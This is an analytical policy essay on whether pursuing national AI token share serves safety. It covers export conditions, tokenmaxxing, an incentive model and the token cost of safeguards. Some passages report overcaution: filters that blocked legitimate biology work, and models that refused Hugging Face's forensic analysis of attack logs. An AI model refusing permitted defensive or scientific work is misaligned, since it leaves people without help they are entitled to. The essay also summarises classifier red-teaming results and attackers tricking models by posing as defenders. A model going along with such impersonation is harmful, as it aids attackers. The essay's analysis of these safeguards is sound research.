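The Gulf chip sales are the best evidence that a supplier's government can turn dependence into security. In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Under a larger deal a year later, Qatar can receive up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, two thirds of them for data centres that American companies operate, according to the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal's conditions cover physical access, remote access and checks on customers' identities, and Commerce describes them as similar to those in its earlier deals in the region.

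These conditions are useful because they make it harder to smuggle the chips out or secretly rent them to a buyer whom American law excludes. They don't govern what the models running on the chips do. Outsiders also can't easily tell how strict the conditions are, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publicizing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports.

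Governments also use their leverage for purposes other than AI security. In July 2026 the United States let the UAE's government and approved companies, including G42, buy advanced chips without a licence. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that Commerce justified the change by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its trade with the United States and its investments there. Better AI security was not among those reasons. Governments usually attach security conditions to licences, so removing the licence requirement gives up one chance to impose them, though approved status may carry conditions of its own.

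A rule from November 2026 is better evidence for the proponents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chip exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The rule will probably prevent some sales, so Washington evidently sometimes puts security ahead of market share. An official whose job depended on a share target would have had a reason to oppose the rule.

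A government can control a hosted model more directly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and that the company shut the models off for everyone. The government later lifted the restrictions. A government can cut off access this way only while the model runs on a company's servers. If a bank in Jakarta has downloaded an open-weight model, neither the developer nor the developer's government can take it back.

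The argument that market share gives a government leverage is weaker for open-weight models, whether Chinese or American. Chinese open-weight models may process most of the tokens on OpenRouter without giving Beijing much power to cut anyone off, and a popular American open-weight model would give Washington just as little. Open-weight models can still bring some influence. CSIS cites research from RAND, another think tank, that they work as soft power by shaping developer communities, technical education and standards. Users may also want the developer's next version. But neither kind of influence would let a government demand, for example, that a foreign data centre check its customers.

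Using leverage also gives customers a reason to avoid depending on the supplier. An article on the legal site Just Security argues that the American shift away from rules-based export controls is leading India to hedge against heavy reliance on American technology. Kratsios had told his audience in India that the United States was not pursuing vendor lock-in and that American companies could build AI infrastructure for partner countries: "They build it; it's yours." Three months later, at the Milken Institute, he said he wanted countries in the Global South to be "actually reliant on the American tech stack". It would be hard to deliver both, because a country that fully owns and controls its system has little reason to accept new American conditions later. If it did have to accept them, it would have good reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve.

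### Paying for the lead

AI research is expensive, and foreign customers help pay for it. Kratsios said in India that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly 700 billion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2026. He also said that more than three quarters of the billion people using leading American AI platforms were outside the United States. Losing those users would presumably leave the companies with less to spend, including on safety research.

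The premise is about revenue, though, and token counts are a poor measure of it. A company that sells 100 trillion tokens at 10 cents per million takes in 10 million dollars. A second company that sells a tenth as many at 2 dollars per million takes in 20 million. A government that wanted token share would prefer the first company, even though the second brings in more money that could fund research.

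It is also unclear how much of a lead the revenue provides. Graylin puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months in spring 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months, while Chinese models sold at about a tenth of the price. Proponents can answer that the gap would have closed completely with less revenue, which nobody can test. Even if sales do preserve a lead, it helps safety only if someone uses it for that purpose, for example by testing a model for an extra two months because no rival is about to overtake it. A company under pressure to gain market share would be tempted to release the model instead.

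### Who would supply the customers instead

Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, compares AI with nuclear power. In Axios' *Trump's CTO pushes plan to take U.S. AI abroad*, he argues that the United States lost its lead in nuclear technology because of overly burdensome regulation, and that partner countries then turned to China and Russia. The comparison supports the safety argument more strongly than Klein's version of it does. American law requires countries that buy American reactors to make commitments against the spread of nuclear weapons, and the United States loses the chance to obtain those commitments when a country buys a Russian reactor instead. By the same logic, a supplier with strict AI safety conditions can enforce them only on countries that buy from it.

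The nuclear comparison would apply to AI only if American AI exports carried similar conditions. Nuclear buyers accept international inspections of their facilities, but an exported AI package comes with no comparable duty to let anyone inspect how its model behaves. Klein in fact criticized the Biden administration for putting too much weight on safety and risk at the expense of adoption.

Kratsios says that choosing American over Chinese infrastructure reduces the risk of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and that American models come without "embedded political orthodoxies". The worry about backdoors is strongest for equipment that Huawei installs and maintains. It is weaker for a model downloaded to a customer's own server, which need not send any data to China, although the model could still contain hidden behaviour. In response to concerns about accountability, Graylin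 says China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world and its government reviews models before their public release. Much of that review concerns political content, so passing it is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help someone attack a power grid. Finding that out requires safety tests of the models themselves, whichever country they come from.

### Finding faults through use

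A rare fault is easy to miss in testing. If a model fails dangerously in a fraction p of requests, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n independent requests is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a failure occurs once in a million requests. Ten thousand test requests have about a 1 percent chance of producing it, and three million ordinary requests have about a 95 percent chance. This is an advantage of wide use, as is the variety of things people ask for, which no laboratory can fully reproduce.

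The advantage levels off quickly, however. Doubling requests from three million to six million raises the chance only from 95 to 99.8 percent. Three million agent requests of average length contain about 260 billion tokens, and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had about 2 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-November, would process that many in roughly eleven hours. A developer needs some users to find rare faults, but not most of the world's. It also needs to see the failures, which the developer of a downloaded model usually can't do unless users report them.

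The events of June 2026 are about the closest thing to a test of whether public use exposes faults that testing misses. The order against Anthropic came soon after the company released Fable 5, and the dispute centred on a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Duque (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*, notes that the facts are disputed, so it is not clear that public use exposed anything testing would have missed. If it did, it also exposed the public to the fault. That is an acceptable way to learn about ordinary errors, such as a wrong date, but if a model can help someone make a biological weapon, people might first discover this through a disaster.

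The rollout of an earlier Mythos model was more cautious. At the Milken Institute, Kratsios described how selected defenders were using it to find and fix weaknesses in important computer systems before any public release. This limited access kept the model's token count low, and much of the safety benefit came from delaying public release.

### Whether there is a race to win

All of this assumes that AI is a contest in which one country's position matters a lot. Scott Alexander challenged that assumption in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten written before GPT-5 was released. Alexander points out that Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power between countries didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity. A race matters when the first to cross some threshold gains an overwhelming advantage, as with nuclear weapons.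 AI might have such a threshold if a system could rapidly improve itself, but then whether the system does what its makers intend would matter more than anything else. Alexander objects to people who treat AI as an ordinary technology when someone raises safety, but as a decisive one when someone proposes a delay.

The case for a token target depends on whether AI resembles electricity or has a capability threshold. If it resembles electricity, a large market share brings profits and some influence, and there is time to make the product safe. If there is a threshold, the most capable system matters more than the most used one. A country could then supply 80 percent of the world's tokens while a rival crossed the threshold in a laboratory with no customers.

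Proponents reasonably answer that influence can come from use well before any threshold. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, call the contest to deploy AI around the world "in many ways more immediate" than the one to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what a country that reached AGI a year before China would do with the year. It could sabotage its rivals, try to ban them, share the technology or just enjoy the economic growth until they caught up, and Gwern finds that advocates of racing rarely say which. An advocate of market share could reply that the leader should spend the year building data centres abroad under its own security rules, since these would outlast the lead. This plan is more concrete than most, but it depends on the leader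 having rules worth spreading.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) that the race among companies and governments doesn't show that going fast serves even their selfish interests. Grace compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that another city will get the treasure first, when nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. If AI systems turn out to be untrustworthy, the countries that use them most will be in the most trouble, whoever sold them.

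Graylin accepts that the United States and China are competing but denies that there is a finish line. He sees something closer to a platform race, where several countries can win and "the key metric is diffusion", by which he means how broadly and effectively industries adopt AI. This is different from token share. An American factory that works better because of a Chinese model increases American diffusion but reduces American token share. Graylin also wants the two governments to cooperate on safety, and a share target would make this harder. Shares always add up to 100 percent, so one country can gain share only if another loses it, even if both are better off.

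### Volume or secure supply

A target for token volume makes sense only if the safety benefits keep growing with the number of tokens. This is most plausible for hosted models. If American companies served the tokens from their own servers, monitored them for misuse, charged enough to fund research and used stronger safeguards than the competitor they displaced, each additional token would move some use from a less safe system to a safer one. All of these conditions are necessary, but a token count measures none of them, so a government could reach its target with cheap, unmonitored tokens.

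The arguments from infrastructure and leverage support a different policy of supplying particular partners on secure terms. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, recommends concentrating on "swing markets", where private companies may invest less than a country's strategic importance warrants. Axios reports that Anthropic asked the government to put close allies first. Neither approach requires a majority of the world's tokens. Government promotion may also have little effect on the total. Leicht, in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, expects most computing capacity abroad to go where the big cloud companies choose to build, and sees the value of promotion in uses the market would neglect, such as public services in countries with little commercial demand.

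Suppose a health ministry in one of those countries runs its patient records on an American system, under strict security conditions, and uses a billion tokens a month. This is close to an ideal export under the secure-supply argument, but a month of this use adds the same amount to a token count as fifty AI-generated videos of 20 million tokens each.

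## What happens when token volume becomes the target

The gaps in a token count do little harm as long as people only monitor it. If a government rewarded companies for raising the count, they would have a reason to produce tokens nobody needs and to neglect whatever the count leaves out. No government has set such a target, but several large technology companies rewarded their staff for using tokens in 2025 and 2026.

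### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the more heavily officials rely on a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it and the more it will distort the work it was supposed to monitor.

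Both kinds of damage appeared when American police forces came under pressure to raise their clearance rates, the proportion of crimes they solved. Some forces failed to record complaints, which made the statistic unreliable. In some places, burglars could also get lighter sentences by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, apparently including some they had not committed, which undermined justice as well as the statistic.

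*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a proxy, a number that stands in for the real goal, can fail. The simplest is that the proxy is noisy. Suppose a lab's token count reflects its usefulness plus some unrelated error, such as how wordy its model is, and that both follow bell curves with the same spread across labs. A lab 10 points above average on tokens can then be expected to be only about 5 points above average on usefulness, because labs with high counts tend to have the error in their favour. A prize for the lab with the most tokens would therefore partly reward wordiness.

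A relationship can also hold over the ordinary range and fail outside it. An engineer who uses ten million tokens a month has probably found more uses for AI than a colleague who uses ten thousand, but the pattern may not continue to ten billion. The people in charge may also change the number directly without changing what it is meant to measure, like a teacher who alters students' grades. A statistics office could raise its country's token share this way by starting to count video or companies' internal use.

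When a target carries a reward, people may learn what earns it and supply exactly that. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Token volume is easier to inflate, because a short program can call a model all night.

A target that fails may be useless or harmful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If extreme differences are common enough, which statisticians call a long tail, pushing the measure up can set the goal back. Harm from AI plausibly has a long tail, because almost all requests are harmless and a very few could do enormous damage. A token target might therefore reduce safety, although nobody has measured the distribution.

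### "Tokenmaxxing"

Silicon Valley companies came close to testing token targets in the spring of 2026, when they ranked employees by the tokens they used. People called the resulting behaviour "tokenmaxxing". At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard named "Claudeonomics", after Anthropic's model Claude. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that it covered more than 85,000 staff and gave titles such as "Token Legend" to people among the top 250.

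Meta's staff used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days. That is about 2 trillion a day, roughly half of what OpenRouter was handling for all its customers in early April. The top user's 281 billion tokens averaged 108,000 a second, about the length of a novel. Most of this was presumably agents rereading their own files, but no one person could have checked more than a small fraction of the results. Munis calculates that this user alone could have cost Meta more than $1.4 million.

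Gergely, in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, collected accounts from staff at Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce. Together with press reports on Amazon, they show what the companies encouraged and how some employees responded:

| Company | What it displayed or encouraged | What some staff did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Rank among the top 250 token users | Ran agents that achieved little | Leaderboard came down in April |
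| Amazon | Rank on "KiroRank"; weekly AI use by over 80% of developers | Gave agents unnecessary tasks | KiroRank closed in May |
| Microsoft | Dashboards of AI use | Built prototypes to throw away | New limits on token use by August |
| Salesforce | Spending of at least 170 dollars a month | Requested software they would never ship | Some departments dropped their upper limits |

An engineer at Microsoft admitted asking a model questions that the company's documentation already answered, and waiting ten times as long for the reply, out of worry about looking like somebody who "uses too little AI". At Salesforce, engineers looked up their colleagues' spending and aimed to spend slightly more than the average.

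Token volume can become a target without a formal reward. Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that Amazon told employees token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several believed managers were watching it anyway. Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) describes colleagues using an internal tool, MeshClaw, to automate activity that nobody needed. A national statistic could become a target in the same way. China's daily token count carries no official reward, but state-owned companies already announce their own volumes.

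Amazon's senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff that the leaderboard had begun with "good intentions" but had raised the company's costs, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* Amazon said the leaderboard had never been an official tool. The Miami Herald reports that the company replaced it with "normalized deployments", a measure of AI-assisted code that ships. The new measure is much closer to what Amazon wants, but a deployment that later breaks something presumably counts as much as one that works. Engineers at Meta told Gergely that careless AI-generated code had caused some of the outages there.

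The fashion for heavy token use ended more because of cost than principle. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months and then capped spending at 1,500 dollars per employee per month, according to *Cognition CEO says tech companies got 'carried away' with token leaderboards* (Rogelberg, 2026). *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) adds Meta and AT&T to the companies with caps. By August Microsoft had told an engineer that it was not optimizing for tokenmaxxing, according to *'Tokenmaxxing is not what we are optimizing for'* (Moore, 2026). The most vocal advocates of heavy use often sold the products. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which makes the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on 500,000 dollars a year used less than 250,000 dollars' worth of tokens.

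There is a case for the leaderboards, though. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, disliked Amazon's ranking but pointed out that most people won't change how they work without some incentive. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said his best engineer spent the equivalent of their salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive. 张's *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流"* reports that Databricks, a data company, still sets no limit for its engineers, and warns that caps may also cut the productivity gains that justified the spending. Even some of the waste may have been useful. One engineer at Meta suspected that the leaderboard's real purpose was to generate records of agents at work, which Meta could use to train its next coding model.

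Shopify, which built its leaderboard in 2025, had a better experience. Its head of engineering, Farhan Thawar, asks the biggest spenders what they are doing with their tokens. The company also cuts off access when someone's spending jumps within a day, which has revealed runaway agents and faults in its own systems. Thawar later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition. These measures in effect made token use an indicator again rather than a target.

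These are mostly anecdotes from unnamed sources, and no company has published what share of its tokens was wasted. Padding probably doesn't explain much of the overall growth in tokens. Nearly half of the tokens that OpenRouter handled in the year to November 2026 came in the last eight full weeks, months after Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings.

A national target would be harder to pad in one respect, because a government can't order foreign customers to waste tokens they pay for. But the companies stopped because they were paying for the tokens. If a government subsidised the tokens, taxpayers would pay, while the companies and officials involved would both prefer a higher token count. Waste can also be unintentional. Yang describes AI bots on shopping sites that haggle with one another and use large volumes of tokens without producing any real business.

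### When safety is harder to count

Padding wastes money but usually hurts nobody. The greater worry for safety is that a lab will move its limited staff, chips and time towards whatever earns the reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) provides the standard theory of how a reward changes what people work on as well as how hard they work. A factory that pays workers by the item may get more items of lower quality, or worn-out machines. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect curiosity and writing.

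A small version of the theory fits an AI lab. Suppose the lab puts effort *a* into raising its token volume and effort *s* into safety. It earns β for each unit of volume effort and γ for each unit of safety effort. The reward for safety need not come from a government, since customers, courts or the founders' own convictions can also supply it. The lab's efforts cost it:

(a² + s²) ÷ 2 + k × a × s

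The squared terms make each additional unit of effort more expensive than the last. The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the two efforts interact. If k is positive, work on volume makes safety work more expensive, perhaps because both need the same engineers. If k is negative, each makes the other cheaper, as when one set of tests catches both dangerous and useless answers.

The lab does best where the reward for each kind of effort equals the cost of a little more of it:

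- β = a + k × s
- γ = s + k × a

Solving the two equations gives the lab's choices, as long as neither comes out negative:

- a = (β − kγ) ÷ (1 − k²)
- s = (γ − kβ) ÷ (1 − k²)

Now suppose that a token target raises β from 0.6 to 1.0, while γ stays at 0.6:

| Interaction | Volume effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (k = 0.5) | 0.40 → 0.93 | 0.40 → 0.13 |
| No interaction (k = 0) | 0.60 → 1.00 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
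| They support each other (k = −0.5) | 1.20 → 1.73 | 1.20 → 1.47 |

The same target cuts safety effort by two thirds in the top row and raises it by more than a fifth in the bottom row. If volume and safety compete and β reaches 1.2, safety effort falls to zero. The numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the target's effect depends on whether volume and safety compete, which is an empirical question. The answer probably differs between safeguards, since a refusal shortens a conversation while a more reliable agent attracts customers.

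Where volume and safety do compete, the obvious remedy is to reward both. Raising γ from 0.6 to 0.8 would bring safety effort back to 0.40 in the top row. Rewarding safety works only if somebody can measure it well enough. Otherwise, as Holmstrom and Milgrom show, the only way to encourage the unmeasured task is to weaken the reward for the measured one.

Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate this with a contractor who renovates a house. The owner can easily measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is careful. If the job is worthless without care, the best contract pays a fixed price with no bonus for speed. This assumes the contractor will do some work without a bonus, and it seems fair to assume that most labs would likewise do some safety work. On this reasoning, a government that can't yet measure safety should have no token target, even if it can count tokens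 perfectly.

The theory also suggests less drastic answers. Manufacturers that pay workers by the item often monitor quality carefully, so a volume target is less dangerous alongside strong independent testing. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A government could likewise have one agency promote exports and another test models, and give the testers no credit for sales. Labs can only partly separate the work this way, because many safeguards run inside the same product that generates the tokens.

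### From a national target to a lab

A government can't directly set β for a private company, so it would have to work through money, contracts and permits. Chongqing's vouchers for token services are about the closest existing case, although the city has no target for token share. If a million tokens cost 10 cents to serve and a voucher covers 8 cents, the company can charge 2 cents and still break even. A voucher for each completed tax return would subsidise AI just as well without rewarding companies for using more tokens than the work needs.

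It's unclear how much subsidies explain the low prices of Chinese models. The investor Minevich (2026) writes in *The AI 'death zone' is here* that state support reduced Chinese labs' costs, but gives no amount. Minevich also credits engineering. American export controls left the labs short of chips, so they designed models that need less computing for each answer.

Officials with a share target could similarly reserve the American exports programme's financing referrals and faster licence reviews for the packages with the highest expected volume. Minevich wants Washington to support American open-weight models with purchasing incentives. A ministry could also buy from the most used lab, or have its own staff run routine paperwork through a chatbot to improve the figures, much as Salesforce's engineers did.

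Lighter regulation reduces the reward for safety instead of raising the reward for volume. In the model, cutting γ from 0.6 to 0.4 while β stays at 0.6 lowers safety effort from 0.40 to 0.13 if the two efforts compete, the same fall that the higher token reward caused. If the efforts support each other, safety effort still falls, from 1.20 to 0.93. A volume reward might therefore help or harm safety, but removing a penalty for unsafe products reduces safety effort in both cases. A government that wanted more tokens would do less damage by paying for them than by relaxing its safety rules.

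### How companies already compete for volume

AI companies already compete for users without a national target, so their present behaviour is a fair guide to what they would do more of under one. Most visibly, they cut prices. Minevich reports that the Chinese company Xiaomi cut the price of its MiMo models by up to 99 percent in May 2026, and that MiMo V2.5 was the most used model on OpenRouter in July. In *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, Landymore (2026) argues that AI companies are in effect subsidising tokens to win customers, and that tokens may never be so cheap again.

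Some companies go further and offer free versions, as Nvidia does with Nemotron. Companies also promote smaller, faster models. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from its cheaper line, accounted for 31 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 16 November. Agents' requests are also getting longer. On OpenRouter, the average agent request was 11 times as long as a human user's in December 2025 and 24 times as long in October 2026.

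OpenRouter reports that paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending on them grew 8.4-fold from early January to late November 2026. The average price therefore fell by 84 percent, since 8.4 ÷ 52 is about 0.16. If the lower price had caused all of the growth, each 1 percent off the price would have brought in about 2.2 percent more tokens. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because open-weight models also became good enough during the year to run agents. Not every product became 84 percent cheaper. The average also fell because customers moved to cheaper models and, probably, because agents brought in more discounted cached text.

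The falling price matters for safety because safeguards cost money. A company that spends a fixed share of its revenue on safety would have had 84 percent less for each token in November than in January. Testing a model before release costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a company whose revenue grew 8.4 times could afford far more of it. But monitoring grows with token volume, because a system that looks for misuse has to read what users and models write, and there was 52 times as much to read. If the monitor is itself a cheap AI model, its cost per token will fall too, but if people have to review the suspicious cases, their wages won't fall by as much.

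Customers push in the other direction because they want the job done for less. Since early October, spending on OpenRouter has not kept up with token growth, and the company suggests customers may be managing costs more carefully. By late July, AI costs at some workplaces had risen without a similar rise in productivity, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026).

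A volume target would work against this thrift. A lab that teaches its agent to finish a job in fewer steps loses token volume, unless the lower cost attracts enough new work to make up the difference. Yin Hao of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls tokens a new production factor, alongside labour and capital (Jiang, 2026, *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference*). On that view a token is an input, and a well-run factory tries to use less input for each thing it makes.

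### Harm per token and total harm

A lab can make its model safer and still cause more harm in total, because total harm depends on use as well:

total harm = number of tokens × average harm per token

OpenRouter's total volume grew 25-fold in a year, from 127 trillion tokens to 3.13 quadrillion. If the average harm per token halved over the same period, total harm would still be 12.5 times as high. For total harm to stay the same, harm per token would have to fall by 96 percent.

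In the multitask model, total harm can rise even in the favourable case, where volume and safety support each other. The higher token reward then raises safety effort by 22 percent and volume effort by 44 percent. If tokens rise in proportion to volume effort and harm per token is inversely proportional to safety effort, total harm rises by 18 percent. Under the same assumptions, it goes up sevenfold when volume and safety compete.

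Tokens are a crude unit for this calculation. Part of the 25-fold increase came from longer requests, and an agent that rereads a file twenty times does not create twenty chances of harm. For ordinary mistakes, counting tasks would be better. For the worst misuse, the number of people who want to cause a disaster and can get useful help probably matters more, and that number doesn't rise 25-fold because programmers run longer agents. However, harm per task may be rising as agents take over more of the work, because an agent can delete a database that a chatbot could only give bad advice about.

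The net harm from extra tokens also depends on whether they replace use of a more harmful rival. Tokens used only because the price fell replace nothing, so any harm they cause is additional.

The main objection to the exposure calculation is that it leaves out the benefits. If the average token does more good than harm, 25 times as many tokens do 25 times as much net good, even with no improvement in safety. People use AI to write software, understand a diagnosis or learn a language, and low prices bring it to people who could not otherwise afford it. These benefits could still outweigh a 12.5-fold increase in harm.

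This is a strong objection to judging AI by its total harm, but a weaker defence of a token target. A target adds tokens that people wouldn't otherwise have bought, and these are likely to be worth less than average. A customer who pays full price presumably expects some benefit, but the Microsoft engineer's discarded prototypes benefited nobody, except perhaps the company that sold the tokens. The buyer may also benefit while someone else is harmed, as when a fraudster uses AI to write a convincing email.

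Defenders get cheap access too. Suppose an agent needs 500 million tokens to check a hospital's software for security weaknesses. At the average prices that agents paid on OpenRouter, the check would have cost 500 dollars in early January and 60 dollars in the week of 9 November. A small hospital might be able to afford the lower price every month. Attackers pay the same lower prices, but the hospital can examine its systems from the inside and repair a weakness before anyone exploits it.

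How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company with a good security team can fix a fault within hours, while a hospital with nobody to install updates gains little from a list of its weaknesses. Defenders in biology are even worse off, because a vaccine takes far longer to make and distribute than a software update.

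## What safeguards cost in tokens, and which safety work earns none

In the multitask model, a token target harms safety where volume and safety compete for effort. How strongly they compete depends on the safeguard. Some safeguards refuse requests, some use computing power that could have served customers, and others restrict who may use a model or delay its release.

Suppose a lab expects to sell a model for 120 days before its successor arrives, with the same demand every day.

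| Safeguard | Assumption | Tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | A filter refuses 0.4% of requests | 0.4% |
| Filter computation | The filter adds 23.7% to computing, and the lab has no spare chips | 19% |
| Restricted access | For 30 days, only customers with a tenth of the demand may use the model | 22.5% |
| Delay | The lab releases the model 14 days late | 11.7% |

The 23.7 percent increase in computing is a real figure from 2025, and the other inputs are invented. With that increase, a lab can serve only 81 percent as many tokens with the same computing. The two-week delay loses 29 times as many tokens as the refusals, so a lab with a token target would give up its delays long before it tried to reduce its refusals.

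The loss from a real delay would probably be less than 11.7 percent, because many customers would keep using the lab's previous model. If three quarters of the demand stayed with that model, the loss would be 2.9 percent. It would be larger if a rival released a better model during those two weeks and kept the customers who switched.

### The falling price of a filter

Anthropic guards its models with "constitutional classifiers", separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. The company trains them using a written list of permitted and forbidden content, and the early versions mainly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tested one on 5,000 random conversations with Claude. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, which Anthropic noted was not statistically significant.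 The computing needed rose by 23.7 percent.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the filter that needs far less computing because it checks traffic in two stages. The first is a probe, a very small calculation on numbers the main model already produced while writing its answer. The probe sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to a second classifier, which uses more computing and judges each answer together with the question. Over a month of real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 percent of queries. Anthropic puts the additional computing at about 1 percent, so a lab with no spare chips would now lose about 1 percent of its tokens instead of 19 percent.

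The filter that uses less compute seems to protect at least as well. Testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. The lower rate could be luck. At the older design's rate, testers would have found three or four weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The evidence is also weaker because the researchers all work for Anthropic, which sells the models.

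Competition for volume encourages companies that sell tokens to make their filters precise and cheap to run. But this incentive depends on the counting rules. If internal use counts, a filter that rereads every conversation would add to the company's total while a probe would add nothing, so the more wasteful design would score higher.

### Broad filters and interrupted agents

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used much broader filters, which covered cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry. The system passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing them. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes requests the filters were right to catch, so they caught harmless requests even less often.

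A fallback of this kind barely reduces token share, because both models are American and come from the same company. It hurts particular users instead. Biologists could hardly use Fable 5 for their work, and its measured accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93 to 56 percent, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*.

The company could have waited for a more precise filter, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that this would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". In the example above, a 30-day delay loses 25 percent of the tokens, so a lab that cared only about volume would have made the same choice not to wait. That choice was also defensible on safety grounds, since the filters erred towards blocking.

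The lab's harder decision is how quickly to narrow the filter when customers complain after launch. In August, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent but still sent virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to a weaker model. It said the new filter "would still generally trigger" on harmful content but gave no figure for dangerous requests that got through. Customers are much more likely to notice a harmless request that a filter blocks than a dangerous one that it misses. The next release also cut the price of cached input by 75 percent, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), making Fable cheaper for agents.

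Even a low error rate causes more trouble with agents. According to an Anthropic help page, the checks on newer Claude models cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent can trigger a filter with text that its user never typed. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with every request. If a filter wrongly flagged 0.05 percent of requests, about 5 percent of agentic conversations with 112 turns, the average on OpenRouter, would have a false alarm. At 0.4 percent, the share would be 36 percent. The real shares are probably lower, because false alarms cluster in conversations about sensitive subjects. But the twenty-step agent in the earlier example would lose two thirds of its tokens if a filter stopped it after ten steps, because the later steps involve the most rereading.

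### A defender locked out

In July 2026 an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried using leading commercial models to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events, but safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days.

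Hugging Face did not name the companies whose models had refused, but *Open Source For You* (2026) identifies the models as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. *Fortune* (2026) reported that Sacks, who had left the White House by then, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do. "We're only making ourselves less competitive," he wrote. Krishnan complained to *Law, disrupted* of "way too aggressive refusal rates".

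Hugging Face, the victim, drew a milder lesson, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising other companies to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. Because Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 itself, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials also stayed inside the company, which would have been a good reason to run its own model even if the commercial models had answered its requests.

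Sacks's argument works when a freely available Chinese model would help an attacker as much as the American one. That is plausible for reading logs, but much less so for finding new weaknesses with the strongest American model, where a refusal may deny attackers something they can't get elsewhere. Filters also can't rely on users' claims to be defenders, because attackers in recent breaches tricked models by posing as defenders, as Soni and Singh report for Reuters.

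The obvious remedy is to verify defenders in advance. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. Such programmes lose few tokens, but they need staff to check applicants, and a company that applies during an attack may get approval too late.

The episode probably had little direct effect on measured token share. Hugging Face ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, and no public count includes those tokens. The indirect effect could be larger if the publicity persuaded other companies to try the model.

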